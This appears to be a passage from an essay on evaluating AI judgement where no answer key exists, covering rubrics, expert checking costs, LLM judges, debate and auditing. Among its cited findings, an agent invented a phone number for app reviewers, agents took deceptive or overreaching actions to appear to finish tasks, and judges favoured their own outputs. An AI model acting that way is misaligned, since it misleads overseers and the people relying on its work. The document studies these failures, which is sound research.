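Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein draw a related distinction in their book *Noise* (2021). A *predictive judgement*, such as how long project B will take, has a true value that the estimate can miss. An *evaluative judgement*, such as the right sentence for a crime or the right mark for an essay, has no such value. The distinction matters because their case for reducing noise rests on an equation that needs a true value:

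mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Bias is the distance from the average judgement to the truth, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose three scientists estimate that a project will take 10, 20 and 30 months, and it takes 26. The average estimate is 6 months too low, so bias contributes 36 to the mean squared error and noise contributes about 67, for a total of about 103. If all three had said 20, the error would have been only 36. Now suppose the three scientists give the finished project marks of 10, 20 and 30 out of 40. Persuading them all to give it 20 would remove the noise, but nobody could tell whether it had reduced the error, because there is no outcome to compare the marks with.

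In *Signal failure*, Prospect's reviewer quotes the book's admission that the equation does not apply to evaluative judgements, and objects that criminal sentencing, one of the book's main examples, is such a judgement. The objection seems right about error, although the reviewer accepts that it is still unfair for similar defendants to get different sentences. An examiner likewise has good reason to mark every system by the same standard, even though doing so doesn't make the standard correct.

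Nobody can give raters unlimited information, but an examiner can estimate how much of their disagreement comes from steady differences in what they value. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, describe a method called judgement analysis. A rater scores many cases, and a regression finds the weights on each case's features that best reproduce the scores. The correlation R between the fitted scores and the real ones measures how consistently the rater applies those weights. For two raters,

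agreement ≈ G × R₁ × R₂,

where agreement is the correlation between their scores and G is the correlation between their fitted scores. If two raters have identical weights (G = 1) but apply them with an R of only 0.7, their agreement is 0.49. Two perfectly consistent raters would also agree at 0.49 if their weights differed enough to make G 0.49. More ratings would help in the case of the inconsistent raters, but could not reconcile the consistent ones.

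In one study that Doherty and colleagues cite, R, a measure of each rater's consistency, ranged from 0.45 to 0.70 for 16 insurance managers judging hiring cases, so inconsistency alone could have produced a lot of disagreement. Kahneman and his co-authors also count steady differences in how raters weight features as noise. Doherty and colleagues reply that such differences often reflect honest differences of opinion, which is the better description when no true value exists. A weakness of their method is that a rater who consistently responds to something missing from the list of features will look inconsistent.

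### Is there a right answer to find?

The argument that some judgement tasks have no single right answer runs as follows:

1. The quality of a proposal depends on several features, such as its importance, its tractability (how likely the work is to make progress) and its novelty.
2. When each of two proposals is better in some respect, ranking them requires weighing these features against one another.
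3. More than one set of weights is reasonable, and no further fact shows that one set is correct.
4. Some pairs of proposals change order when the weights change within the reasonable range.
5. Those pairs therefore have no single right order.

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some disputes can rest on respectable arguments and evidence even though no argument can end them. People who dispute whether a picture is painted in oils agree on what would settle the question, but people who dispute whether it is a work of art may not. Gallie imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or official judges, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. One team specialises in speed, and others might specialise in direction or swerve. Every bowler needs some of each quality, but each team's supporters rank those qualities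 differently, so they can disagree about which team plays best.

He also considered the objection that the supporters are talking about different games. He answered that all the teams model their play on the same admired example but disagree about which of its features matter most. Scientists often seem to be in this position, since they can admire the same discoveries and draw different lessons from them. If they shared no such examples, an examiner could reasonably split "good research" into separate concepts and test each one.

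A critic of the third premise can reply that a laboratory's aims determine the weights. A company that must ship a product in two years should care a great deal about tractability, and a scientist there who ignores it has made a mistake. This is often true, so an examiner should ask about aims before concluding that no answer exists. But aims like "produce important research" are compatible with many weightings. A critic can also point out, correctly, that lasting disagreement doesn't prove there is no fact to find, since people have disagreed about plain facts for centuries. The third premise therefore needs support from the kind of question being asked, as well as from experts' disagreement.

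Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to pairs whose order depends on how the criteria are weighted. Experts may agree on most pairs and disagree about the close ones.

### Three experts and two projects

Suppose three experts agree on every fact about two projects. On a ten-point scale, they all give project A 8 for importance, 3 for tractability and 9 for novelty, and they all give project B 6, 9 and 3. They differ only in how much weight they give each criterion.

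| Expert's priority | Weight on importance, tractability, novelty | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Tractability | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Novelty | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 7.6 | 4.8 |

When experts disagree about which criterion matters most, a majority vote can depend on who is on the panel. Suppose five experts choose between projects A and B. Two put importance first and one puts novelty first, and these three vote for A. The other two put tractability first and vote for B. If the examiner replaces one of the importance experts with another tractability expert, B wins three to two, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

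Adding raters to a panel helps when their errors are independent, but when they differ in standards, it brings the majority closer to the most common view in the pool they came from. If 55% of the pool would choose A, a random panel of 1,001 chooses A more than 99.9% of the time. If only 45% would, the panel chooses B just as reliably, so the label looks very secure in both cases.

Majority votes can also contradict one another. Suppose the same three experts compare proposals X, Y and Z. On the same three features, X scores 9, 5 and 1, Y scores 1, 9 and 5, and Z scores 5, 1 and 9. Two of the three experts prefer Y to X, two prefer X to Z, and two prefer Z to Y. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in voting in 1785. If a test used these majority votes as its answer key, any model that ranked the proposals consistently would be marked wrong on at least one pair.

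We can also calculate how often the experts agree outside such cases. If the three features vary independently across proposals with the same normal distribution, any two of these experts rank a random pair of proposals the same way about 72% of the time. If proposals that are strong on one feature tend to be strong on the others, with a correlation of 0.5 between features, the figure rises to 85%. These experts have very different priorities, so real colleagues may agree more often. The reply about the margin is therefore serious, and many judgement tasks can support a useful test, but laboratories mostly seek advice about proposals that are close in quality.

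A test-builder who accepts that some pairs have no single correct ranking can write one standard into a rubric, specify whose preferences count, report the full distribution of verdicts, or score only the items on which different standards give the same result.

### Writing the standard into a rubric

If project A is more important and project B is more tractable, a rubric that gives 60% of the marks to importance may rank A higher, while one that gives 60% to tractability may rank B higher. Graders using either rubric could agree almost perfectly, because its author has already made the contested choice. An LLM judge can then apply the rubric cheaply. But the score measures quality only by that rubric's standard, so a system that follows a different reasonable standard loses marks.

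A test-builder can postpone part of the choice about what counts as good by scoring each feature separately. *DesignTaste* (2026), a test of visual design, states its criteria and reports scores on five dimensions, so readers can see which qualities the judge had to assess. To compare two systems overall, readers still have to decide how much each dimension counts, unless one system leads on all five.

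A rubric may also fail to capture the standard experts use. Doherty and colleagues describe a study of salaries at Bowling Green State University in which faculty members assigned salaries to anonymous profiles. Forty of them also stated how much weight they gave each factor. For all forty, weights inferred from their decisions predicted their other decisions better than the weights they had stated. An expert who writes a rubric by introspection might well produce one they would not follow.

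*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with side-by-side preferences in commercial legal work. It used 30 tasks from a private collection owned by Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. One task is to write an indemnification clause that is more favourable to the client. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three intended levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate), following instructions that raised or lowered six qualities together, including analytical depth, precision and willingness to take a position.

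They then recruited 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with the rubric or compared them in pairs and picked the better of each. The study collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

| | Rubric | Side-by-side preference |
|---|---|---|
| How often the answer of higher intended quality won (chance is 50%) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
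| Rank correlation with the intended order, pooling all judgements on a task | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlation of 0.908 overstates how well individual lawyers did. In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), Russell Yang explained that the figure would move towards 1 if enough lawyers judged independently, even if each was right only 51% of the time. Pooling rubric scores doesn't correct a rubric's errors in this way, because the average approaches whatever order the rubric tends to produce.

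The intended order is also a standard that somebody chose. Yang and colleagues built it because each method has its own definition of quality, so neither can be used to check the other. Court results would not have helped much, since a strong brief can lose on bad facts. An attorney with over 30 years' experience found the differences between the levels realistic, but the experiment still measures which method comes closer to a third standard, set by the instructions to the model. The rubrics often rewarded specific content, such as particular phrases from a deposition. When Yang and colleagues compared answers of different levels on single rubric criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. The rubrics may therefore have been poor measures of legal quality, or decent measures of something the instructions did not vary.

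The preferences are also hard to attribute to quality alone, because the answer of higher intended quality was the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. To test whether length mattered, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 further comparisons, in which they kept each excellent answer and had the model rewrite the other answer to be longer. The lawyers' preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% of these pairs to 43.7%. If length helps an excellent answer as much when it is longer as it hurts when it is shorter, then the excellent answer's win rate is 0.5 + Q + L before the change and 0.5 + Q − L after it, where L is the part associated with length and Q is everything else. This gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so the excellent answer would win about 57% of the time at equal length.

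About two thirds of the original advantage was therefore associated with length. This estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval for the remaining share is 6% to 57%), and Yang and colleagues rightly add that a longer legal analysis may be better because it covers more. Still, the lead of preferences over rubrics is weaker evidence than it appears from the headline figures. The follow-up collected preferences but no rubric scores, so it can't show how large the lead would be at equal length.

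Lawyers with four to seven years of practice preferred the answer intended to be better about 74% of the time, compared with about 56% for the seven lawyers with 20 years or more. Seven people are too few to conclude much from, but the most experienced lawyers may have scored lowest because they valued something the instructions left out, such as brevity.

Yang and colleagues still see a use for rubrics, because a rater's preference does not show why one answer won. A test-builder chooses between a rubric, which anyone can inspect, and the raters' own standard, which they may not be able to state.

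### Naming whose preferences count

A test-builder can also measure agreement with a particular group instead of claiming to measure quality in general. Zhong and colleagues do this, stating that a closer match with a community's later papers does not by itself imply better research.

Scoring against a community's choice gives the question an answer, because the choice is on record, but it doesn't show that the community chose well. The answer also depends on the group. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), a study of people rating chatbot conversations for safety, agreement differed between raters in the United States and India, and between men and women. If a test's raters are described only as "experts" or "people", its users can't tell whose standard a high score meets.

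### Reporting the spread

A test-builder can keep the distribution of the raters' verdicts instead of reducing it to one label. If 60% of experts prefer A, the label is 60/40. The test-builder can then compare a model's distribution of answers with the experts' using *total variation*, which for two options is the difference between the percentage of the model's answers that are A and the percentage of experts who prefer A. A model that always chooses A matches the majority but is 40 points away from the experts, while one that chooses A 58% of the time is 2 points away.

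The label needs many raters to be accurate. In the chatbot study, around a quarter of the conversations drew between 15 and 25 votes on each side. If only three people had rated an evenly divided conversation, all three would have agreed a quarter of the time, making it look clear-cut. For ratings of chatbot safety, Pandita and colleagues put the best number of raters per item as high as 100 on one measure, and few tests could afford 100 specialists per item. However, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, total variation needed the smallest overall budget of the measures the researchers tried.

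A spread in ratings reflects both different standards and noise. Some raters in the chatbot study contradicted their own earlier verdicts when they saw the same conversations again. A 50/50 split could mean that two groups hold stable, opposing views or that everyone is guessing, and an examiner can find out which only by asking the same people again.

Even if a model correctly reports that 60% of experts would choose project A, that figure does not determine which one project a laboratory should fund, because the minority may share the laboratory's aims.

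### Scoring only what different standards agree on

The remaining option is to discard contested items. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes a test built from pairs, with at least three experts per pair and a minimum agreement of 60%. Pairs below that level are labelled "ambiguous" and don't count towards the main score.

How much the rule removes depends on what the percentage means. If it is the share of experts on the majority side, a panel of three or five choosing between two options always passes, because the closest possible splits give 67% and 60%. If it is the share of pairs of experts who agree, a two-to-one split gives 33% and fails, so three experts have to be unanimous. If all the experts came from one school of thought, nearly everything would pass under either definition.

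If the panel is varied and the rule is strict, the remaining items have answers that hold under several standards, which is the closest this kind of task comes to an ordinary answer key. The three experts in the example would all agree on about 58% of random pairs if the features were independent, and on about 77% if the features had a correlation of 0.5. On the pairs where they agree, a model that copied any one expert would score 100%. So would a model that used any blend of their weights, because a proposal that wins under all three weightings also wins under their average. The score would measure whether a model recognises importance, tractability and novelty when all three weightings favour the same proposal, but not how it trades one against another, which decides between A and B.

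## Checking that costs as much as doing the work

Sometimes experts would agree on whether a piece of work is good, and the facts they need to judge it are already available, but gathering those facts takes about as long as doing the work. Marking 1,000 such pieces written by a model therefore takes almost as many expert hours as writing them would have taken.

The cost of checking a task matters mainly relative to the cost of doing it. Let W be the cost of having a competent person do the task, and C the cost of establishing whether someone else has done it well. When C/W is close to 0, an examiner can check every output. When it is close to 1, marking a test of 100 tasks costs about as much as hiring experts to do all 100. For some tasks the ratio is above 1.

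Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes a task where the ratio of checking effort to solving effort is almost 0. The task is to recover two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Finding them is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed answer in a split second by multiplying the two numbers. A formally checked proof is similar. A mathematician may need years to find the proof, but once she has written it in a formal language, a program can confirm that every step follows the rules. A person then only has to check that the formal statement matches what she meant.

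Suppose the laboratory asks a model for a 40-page report on whether the untested method behind project A is likely to work. To check it, an expert has to open the cited papers, redo the calculations and decide whether the conclusion follows. She also has to look for important papers that the report left out, which takes much of the same reading as writing it did. Huyen makes this point about book summaries in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*. Anyone can reject gibberish, but to judge a coherent summary you may have to read the book. A strategy memo is even harder to score, because a perfect check of its facts would not show whether its predictions are right or how the untried alternatives would have turned out.

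The effort needed to check a report also depends on how sure the examiner needs to be. A ten-minute skim may be enough to reject a bad report, but not to accept a good one. As models write more fluently, examiners catch fewer of their mistakes by skimming.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. If so, people can delegate work they could not do themselves, including safety research, and check the results. Leike takes a similar view in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where he imagines a model that writes an entire codebase with subtle bugs that people would struggle to find. If a second model points out a possible bug, a person can confirm it much more easily than they could have found it.

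Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that how long work takes to check, compared with how long it takes to do, depends on the task. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet takes years, though proposing one can take a single sentence. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He calls a task verifiable if everyone agrees which solutions are good, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked. Writing a strategy memo fails at least the first four conditions.

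Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also observes that almost every popular benchmark meets the first four conditions, so there are hardly any difficult-to-verify tasks to compare them with. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) offers a better comparison, from a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting an existing program or finding security holes, but they did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgement. This fits the verifier's law, although such challenges may be harder for other reasons too.

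John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, rejects Christiano's claim in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He says that researching almost any object in his house thoroughly would reveal faults that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them when he bought it because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate safety research to AI to have the same problem. In the comments, he gives the example of a product that works only if all 100 of its makers do their part correctly. If it fails, one of them may never learn whether his part was sound, because finding the fault would be a large project.

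A defender of Christiano can reply that he claims only that checking is easier than doing the work, not that either is easy. A buyer may miss a fault in a refrigerator but would find it far harder to build a better one. The defender can add that a checker can reject anything too complicated to follow and ask for a simpler version. That is good practice, but it doesn't protect a checker who wrongly believes she has understood.

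Wentworth's examples are also less conclusive than he suggests. He concedes that testing his view would take a great deal of work, with deep research into many objects. One reader reported the opposite experience, that researching popular products mostly revealed strengths he had not known about.

Even if checking is easier than doing the work for most tasks, it may take an examiner too long to repeat a thousand times, or it may miss the faults that matter most. One example is also enough to prove that a program has a bug, but not to prove that it has none.

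### Code that passes its tests

Programmers reduce the time they spend checking solutions by writing automatic tests in advance. If the tests take ten hours to write and reading a solution takes one, the tests save time from the eleventh solution on. Wei recommends this kind of preparation, but the tests check only what the programmers thought to include and could express as a test.

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared automatic tests with human review. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. These issues had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand and found that none could be used without changes.

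Four of those 15 had passed every test. One of the four still got the core function wrong, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The staff estimated that fixing each one would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the whole job had taken. METR calls these estimates very rough. The sample is tiny, the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

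METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger and better-controlled comparison. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automatic tests for scoring solutions. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, without knowing who or what had written them. METR estimates that about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, or accepted into the project's code.

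METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model whose changes maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 points lower with maintainers than with the tests. Because the baseline comes from only 47 changes, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly lie between 55% and 81%, which would put the gap anywhere from roughly 17 to 30 points. Even at the lower end, the tests overrated the models.

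The human baseline also shows that expert review does not provide ground truth. Maintainers turned down about a third of the changes their own projects had once approved, perhaps because standards had shifted or because the last details of a change are a matter of opinion. METR adds that the agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally revise after comments, so the gap may reflect missing feedback more than a lack of ability. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

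### An hour for every comparison

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost of expert checking across a wide range of office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect because some models have a recognisable style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

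For their published results, Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times per task and had three experts grade each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour to grade on average. Even at one hour each, scoring one model takes nearly a full working year of expert time.

On these tasks, a professional needed 404 minutes on average to do the work ($361 at typical wages), and an expert needed 109 minutes to review a model's version ($86). C/W is therefore about 0.27 in time and 0.24 in money. Checking was clearly cheaper than doing, as Christiano would expect. But the cost of checking consumed most of the benefit of using a model. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times faster than people did. If an expert reviews its work, keeps it when it beats the human standard (39% of the time) and otherwise does the job herself, the expected time is

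4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which is only 1.12 times faster than working without the model. GPT-4o's work won 12.5% of the time, so using it this way would have been slower than not using it at all. As Patwardhan and colleagues point out, the sum leaves out the fact that people's own work also needs review, which makes the model look worse than it should.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer reaches the right verdict, but two experts who graded the same work agreed only 70.8% of the time, counting it as half a disagreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. When new experts looked at a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they preferred the model's work in 23% of their ratings. About 3% of the losses would have been catastrophic in real use, for example because the model gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. If GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons,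 these catastrophic failures made up a little under 2% of everything it produced. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their savings estimates do not include the cost of such mistakes.

### Studying a few long tasks closely

Because expert checking is slow, some researchers reserve it for a few ambitious tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *open-world evaluation* for a test in which an agent attempts a long, messy task, usually in a real setting, and people study closely how it went. Researchers may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are testing. In earlier work of this kind, agents wrote a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) at a cost of about $20,000 and managed a small office shop.

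Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The run cost about $1,000, of which development took only $25 and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The researchers learned from the agent's logs that it had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which they would have missed if they had recorded only whether it succeeded.

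A single success proves that the agent can do the task but is weak evidence of how often it will, because even an agent with a 5% success rate will sometimes succeed on its first attempt. Kapoor and colleagues agree that these evaluations can't rank models, and they list the need for expert reviewers with plenty of time among the weaknesses. The record of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 5,000 hours to read 100 million tokens, so researchers use models to search the logs and may miss things.

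Apple also decided whether to accept the app, a check that a research report lacks, so the reviewers had to work out how the agent succeeded but not whether it had. An open-world evaluation of strategic advice would show the model's behaviour in the same detail but leave open whether the advice was good.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can read a long report in seconds, so getting a verdict takes almost no time or money. Its verdicts are useful only if they match those careful experts would give.

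*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human raters on 20 collections of text, including translations, summaries and chatbot conversations. GPT-4o came closest to the human raters overall. Its average kappa with them (agreement beyond chance) was 0.28 when they had sorted items into categories, and its average correlation with them was 0.50 when they had given graded scores. Kappa varied widely, from 0.84 on one test of whether answers follow instructions to −0.24 on a set of safety ratings.

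On graded scores, all the models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. They also agreed more closely with people about human-written text than about model-written text. Both results are a problem for testing judgement, where the examiner wants an expert's opinion of a model's work. These models are old, and newer ones may be better judges.

In somewhat more recent results, GDPval's automatic grader, which Patwardhan and colleagues built on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, about five points less than the experts agreed with one another. The difference in accuracy is probably larger. Under the simple formula that converts agreement into accuracy, ignoring ties, experts who agree with one another 71% of the time are right about 82% of the time, and a grader that agrees with them 66% of the time is right about 74% of the time.

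The average agreement also overstates the grader's ability, because agreement was highest for the weakest models. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work so rarely that a grader that always chose the human's version would have agreed with them on most of GPT-4o's tasks. Agreement was lower on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to evidence that models often favour their own answers. The grader also had no internet access and could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend grading by human experts. Nevertheless, according to Kapoor and colleagues, people commonly report GDPval results from GDPval-AA, a version that uses an LLM judge.

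High agreement between a model and people does not prove that the model is right. Huyen cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while the people agreed with one another only 81% of the time. If everyone's errors were independent, GPT-4 would be right about 94% of the time and the people about 89%. But GPT-4 could also reach 85% agreement by sharing the people's mistakes. Other experiments Huyen describes suggest that it shares some of them. GPT-4 preferred answers of about 100 words that contained errors to correct answers half as long, and people also tend to favour longer answers, though less strongly. Bavaresco and colleagues also warn that people and models may agree because they have similar biases.

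### Splitting the work into parts

Nobody can check a 40-page report in a few minutes, but a person or program may be able to check one of its claims that quickly. *JADE* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic system built on this idea. They tested it on 150 real questions from businesses looking for suppliers, such as which certified factories can ship steel tumblers to the United States cheaply.

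Experts first write general principles for the field. A language model turns these into a list of yes-or-no questions for each task, then adds questions about the claims in the particular report. Evidence questions are about facts, such as whether a supplier exists, and a program answers them by searching the web. Reasoning questions are about whether a conclusion follows, and an LLM judge answers them. If the search refutes a factual claim, every conclusion that depends on it scores zero. The final score is the reasoning score multiplied by the average reliability of the evidence, so good reasoning cannot make up for false claims.

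The method saves a lot of expert time. Lin and colleagues needed less than 15 person-days to write their 17 sets of principles, which they reused for all 150 questions. By comparison, 262 physicians spent 11 months writing 48,562 separate criteria for HealthBench, a test of medical answers.

However, small errors in checking the parts add up. Suppose a conclusion rests on five true facts, and the search wrongly refutes each one 5% of the time. The conclusion then scores zero about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵), although nothing is wrong with it. A report can also get every fact right and still recommend the wrong supplier, because it missed a better one or weighed cost against speed badly. Splitting the work makes its facts easy to check, but the LLM judge still has to assess how they fit together, and it may be wrong.

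### Letting models argue

In *debate*, a method that Christiano proposed in 2018 with Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which one has won. Each model has a reason to find the other's mistakes, so the person needs to check only the points they dispute. Debate extends Leike's idea of a second model that points out bugs. For the laboratory's report, one model might defend the conclusion that the untested method will work and another might attack it, perhaps by citing a paper that the report left out. The expert would then read that paper instead of the whole literature.

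Debate works best when a short piece of evidence can settle the dispute. A critic can easily show that a report ignored a paper or got a calculation wrong. It is harder to establish that the report has no serious omissions, because a critic who finds none may not be good enough to spot them. If the dispute is about how much weight to give two considerations, the expert still has to judge that herself.

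The best evidence on complex questions may be debate among people. A reader of Wentworth's post remarked that Wentworth and Christiano had both followed the long debate about AI safety, which had not reached agreement. Another reader was amused that so many smart people disagreed about whether questions usually have easily checked answers. Debate between models could be better, because models can be trained to argue clearly and can be questioned for as long as the judge likes. But an examiner would have to test this on questions with known answers and then hope the result holds for questions without them.

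### Asking the person who has just done the job

Rohuang's *Benchmarking Real Work* proposes getting expert judgement with less effort, from an engineer who has just finished the same task. Before starting, she saves a copy of the project and notes roughly what she plans to do. Afterwards, a language model expands her notes into full instructions and drafts the conditions a good solution should meet, which she checks. An agent then attempts the task from the saved copy, and she or an LLM judge grades the result.

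The engineer already knows what the task involved, which approaches failed and which details matter, so she doesn't have to learn any of it to grade. Rohuang expects her to need less than 5% of the time the task took. At 5%, she could grade 20 attempts in the time it took to do the job once, whereas GDPval's experts could grade fewer than four. The figure is a target rather than a measurement, and it looks optimistic for short jobs. For one that took 1.3 hours, like those in METR's first study, she would have about four minutes per attempt.

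An engineer who has just solved a problem may also mark down a good solution because it differs from hers, and one grader's scores don't show how reliable the grading is. The method works only for tasks that somebody has finished, and rohuang acknowledges that strategy documents and exploratory research are still hard to grade this way. A scientist who has just written a funding recommendation can tell whether a model's version is as thorough as her own, but she doesn't know whether her own was right.

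### Auditing a sample

When nobody can afford to have experts check everything, an examiner can let an LLM judge grade every output and have experts check a random sample. The sample shows how far the judge's pass rate differs from the experts', and the examiner subtracts the difference:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all outputs − (judge's rate on the sample − experts' rate on the sample).

Suppose a judge passes 70% of 1,000 outputs. On a random sample of 50, it passes 68% and the experts pass 52%. The judge's pass rate is 16 points too high, so the corrected rate is 70 − 16 = 54%. At GDPval's pace, the experts would need about 91 hours to grade the 50 outputs, compared with more than 1,800 hours for all 1,000.

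The correction removes the judge's average bias, even if nobody knows its cause, but it may not make the estimate much more precise. In the sample, the judge passed 34 outputs and the experts passed 26. If the judge wrongly passed 10 and wrongly failed 2, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 13 points. The experts' verdicts on the 50 outputs alone would have given 52% with a margin of about 14 points, so the judge's other 950 verdicts added almost no precision. If the judge's only errors had been 8 wrongful passes, the margin would have been about 10 points, and matching it without the judge would have taken about 93 expert audits. A judge therefore saves expert time only to the extent that it agrees with experts on individual outputs. The correction also treats the experts as right, so any mistakes they share remain in the result.

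Rare faults are a harder problem. Suppose 1% of outputs hide a fatal flaw, such as a made-up safety result. The chance that a random sample of 50 contains none of them is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605,

so about 60% of the time the examiner would see no fatal flaw at all. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one from a large stream of outputs, she would need about 300 audits, or more than 540 expert hours at GDPval's pace. If 50 audits do turn up nothing, the true rate could still be almost 6%.

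Fatal flaws in just 1% of outputs can make a system not worth using. If each output saves a company $100 and a fatal flaw costs it $20,000, the company loses an average of about $100 per output at that rate. The corrected pass rate of 54% would hardly change, because it counts a fatal flaw the same as a clumsy paragraph.

An examiner could instead send experts the outputs that look most suspicious. This works well when flawed outputs look different from sound ones, but outputs with hidden flaws don't. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task or appear to have finished it, so agents may hide some flaws from reviewers on purpose. If experts notice only half of the fatal flaws in the outputs they audit, the chance that 50 audits reveal none rises from about 60% to 78%, and the 300 audits become about 600.

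## Scoring without an answer key

Some methods don't even need the expert verdicts that an audit relies on. An examiner can check a system's answers for contradictions, or compare answers from several systems or people, and infer something about accuracy from how well the answers agree.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

Two events can't both happen unless each of them happens, so for any events E and F a forecaster should have

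P(E) ≥ P(E and F).

Suppose a model gives project A a 30% chance of producing a working method and a 40% chance of producing one that other laboratories adopt. At least one of the forecasts is wrong, and the laboratory can see this years before any result. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives a similar example of two forecasts, each of which looks reasonable by itself. A model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning an election by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%.

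The contradiction also proves that better forecasts were available. If the model had answered 0.45 to both questions, the sum of its two Brier scores (the squared errors of its forecasts) would have been lower whatever happened:

| Result | Sum with 0.40 and 0.50 | Sum with 0.45 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate loses or wins by less than 1% | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| The candidate wins by 1% to 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
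| The candidate wins by 5% or more | 0.610 | 0.605 |

But the guaranteed gain is tiny, and it applies only to the two forecasts combined. If the candidate wins by 10%, changing the forecast from 0.50 to 0.45 made it worse.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether consistent models are also accurate. It used ten consistency checks and measured each violation by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts. It then compared the violations with Brier scores on questions that had resolved after the models' training cutoffs. The most informative check was that the chance of E, multiplied by the chance of F given E, should equal the chance of both. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. The simplest check, that the chances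 of an event and its opposite add up to 1, had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36, so it predicted accuracy only on the first set.

Some of this correlation exists because better models are better at most things. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, also correlated with their forecasting error, at 0.55 and 0.38. Paleka and colleagues therefore tried changing consistency directly, by adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts until they came closer to satisfying a chosen check. The forecasts became more consistent on that check, but did not reliably become more consistent on others or more accurate. Training for accuracy seems to work better. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models trained on forecasting outcomes also became more consistent, without being trained for consistency.

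A forecaster who knows nothing can also pass several checks by answering 50% to every question, because she will never contradict herself about opposites or rewordings. Consistency is therefore only weak evidence of accuracy, although an inconsistency does prove an error. The easy checks may also no longer separate leading models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested did extremely well on two of them.

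### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

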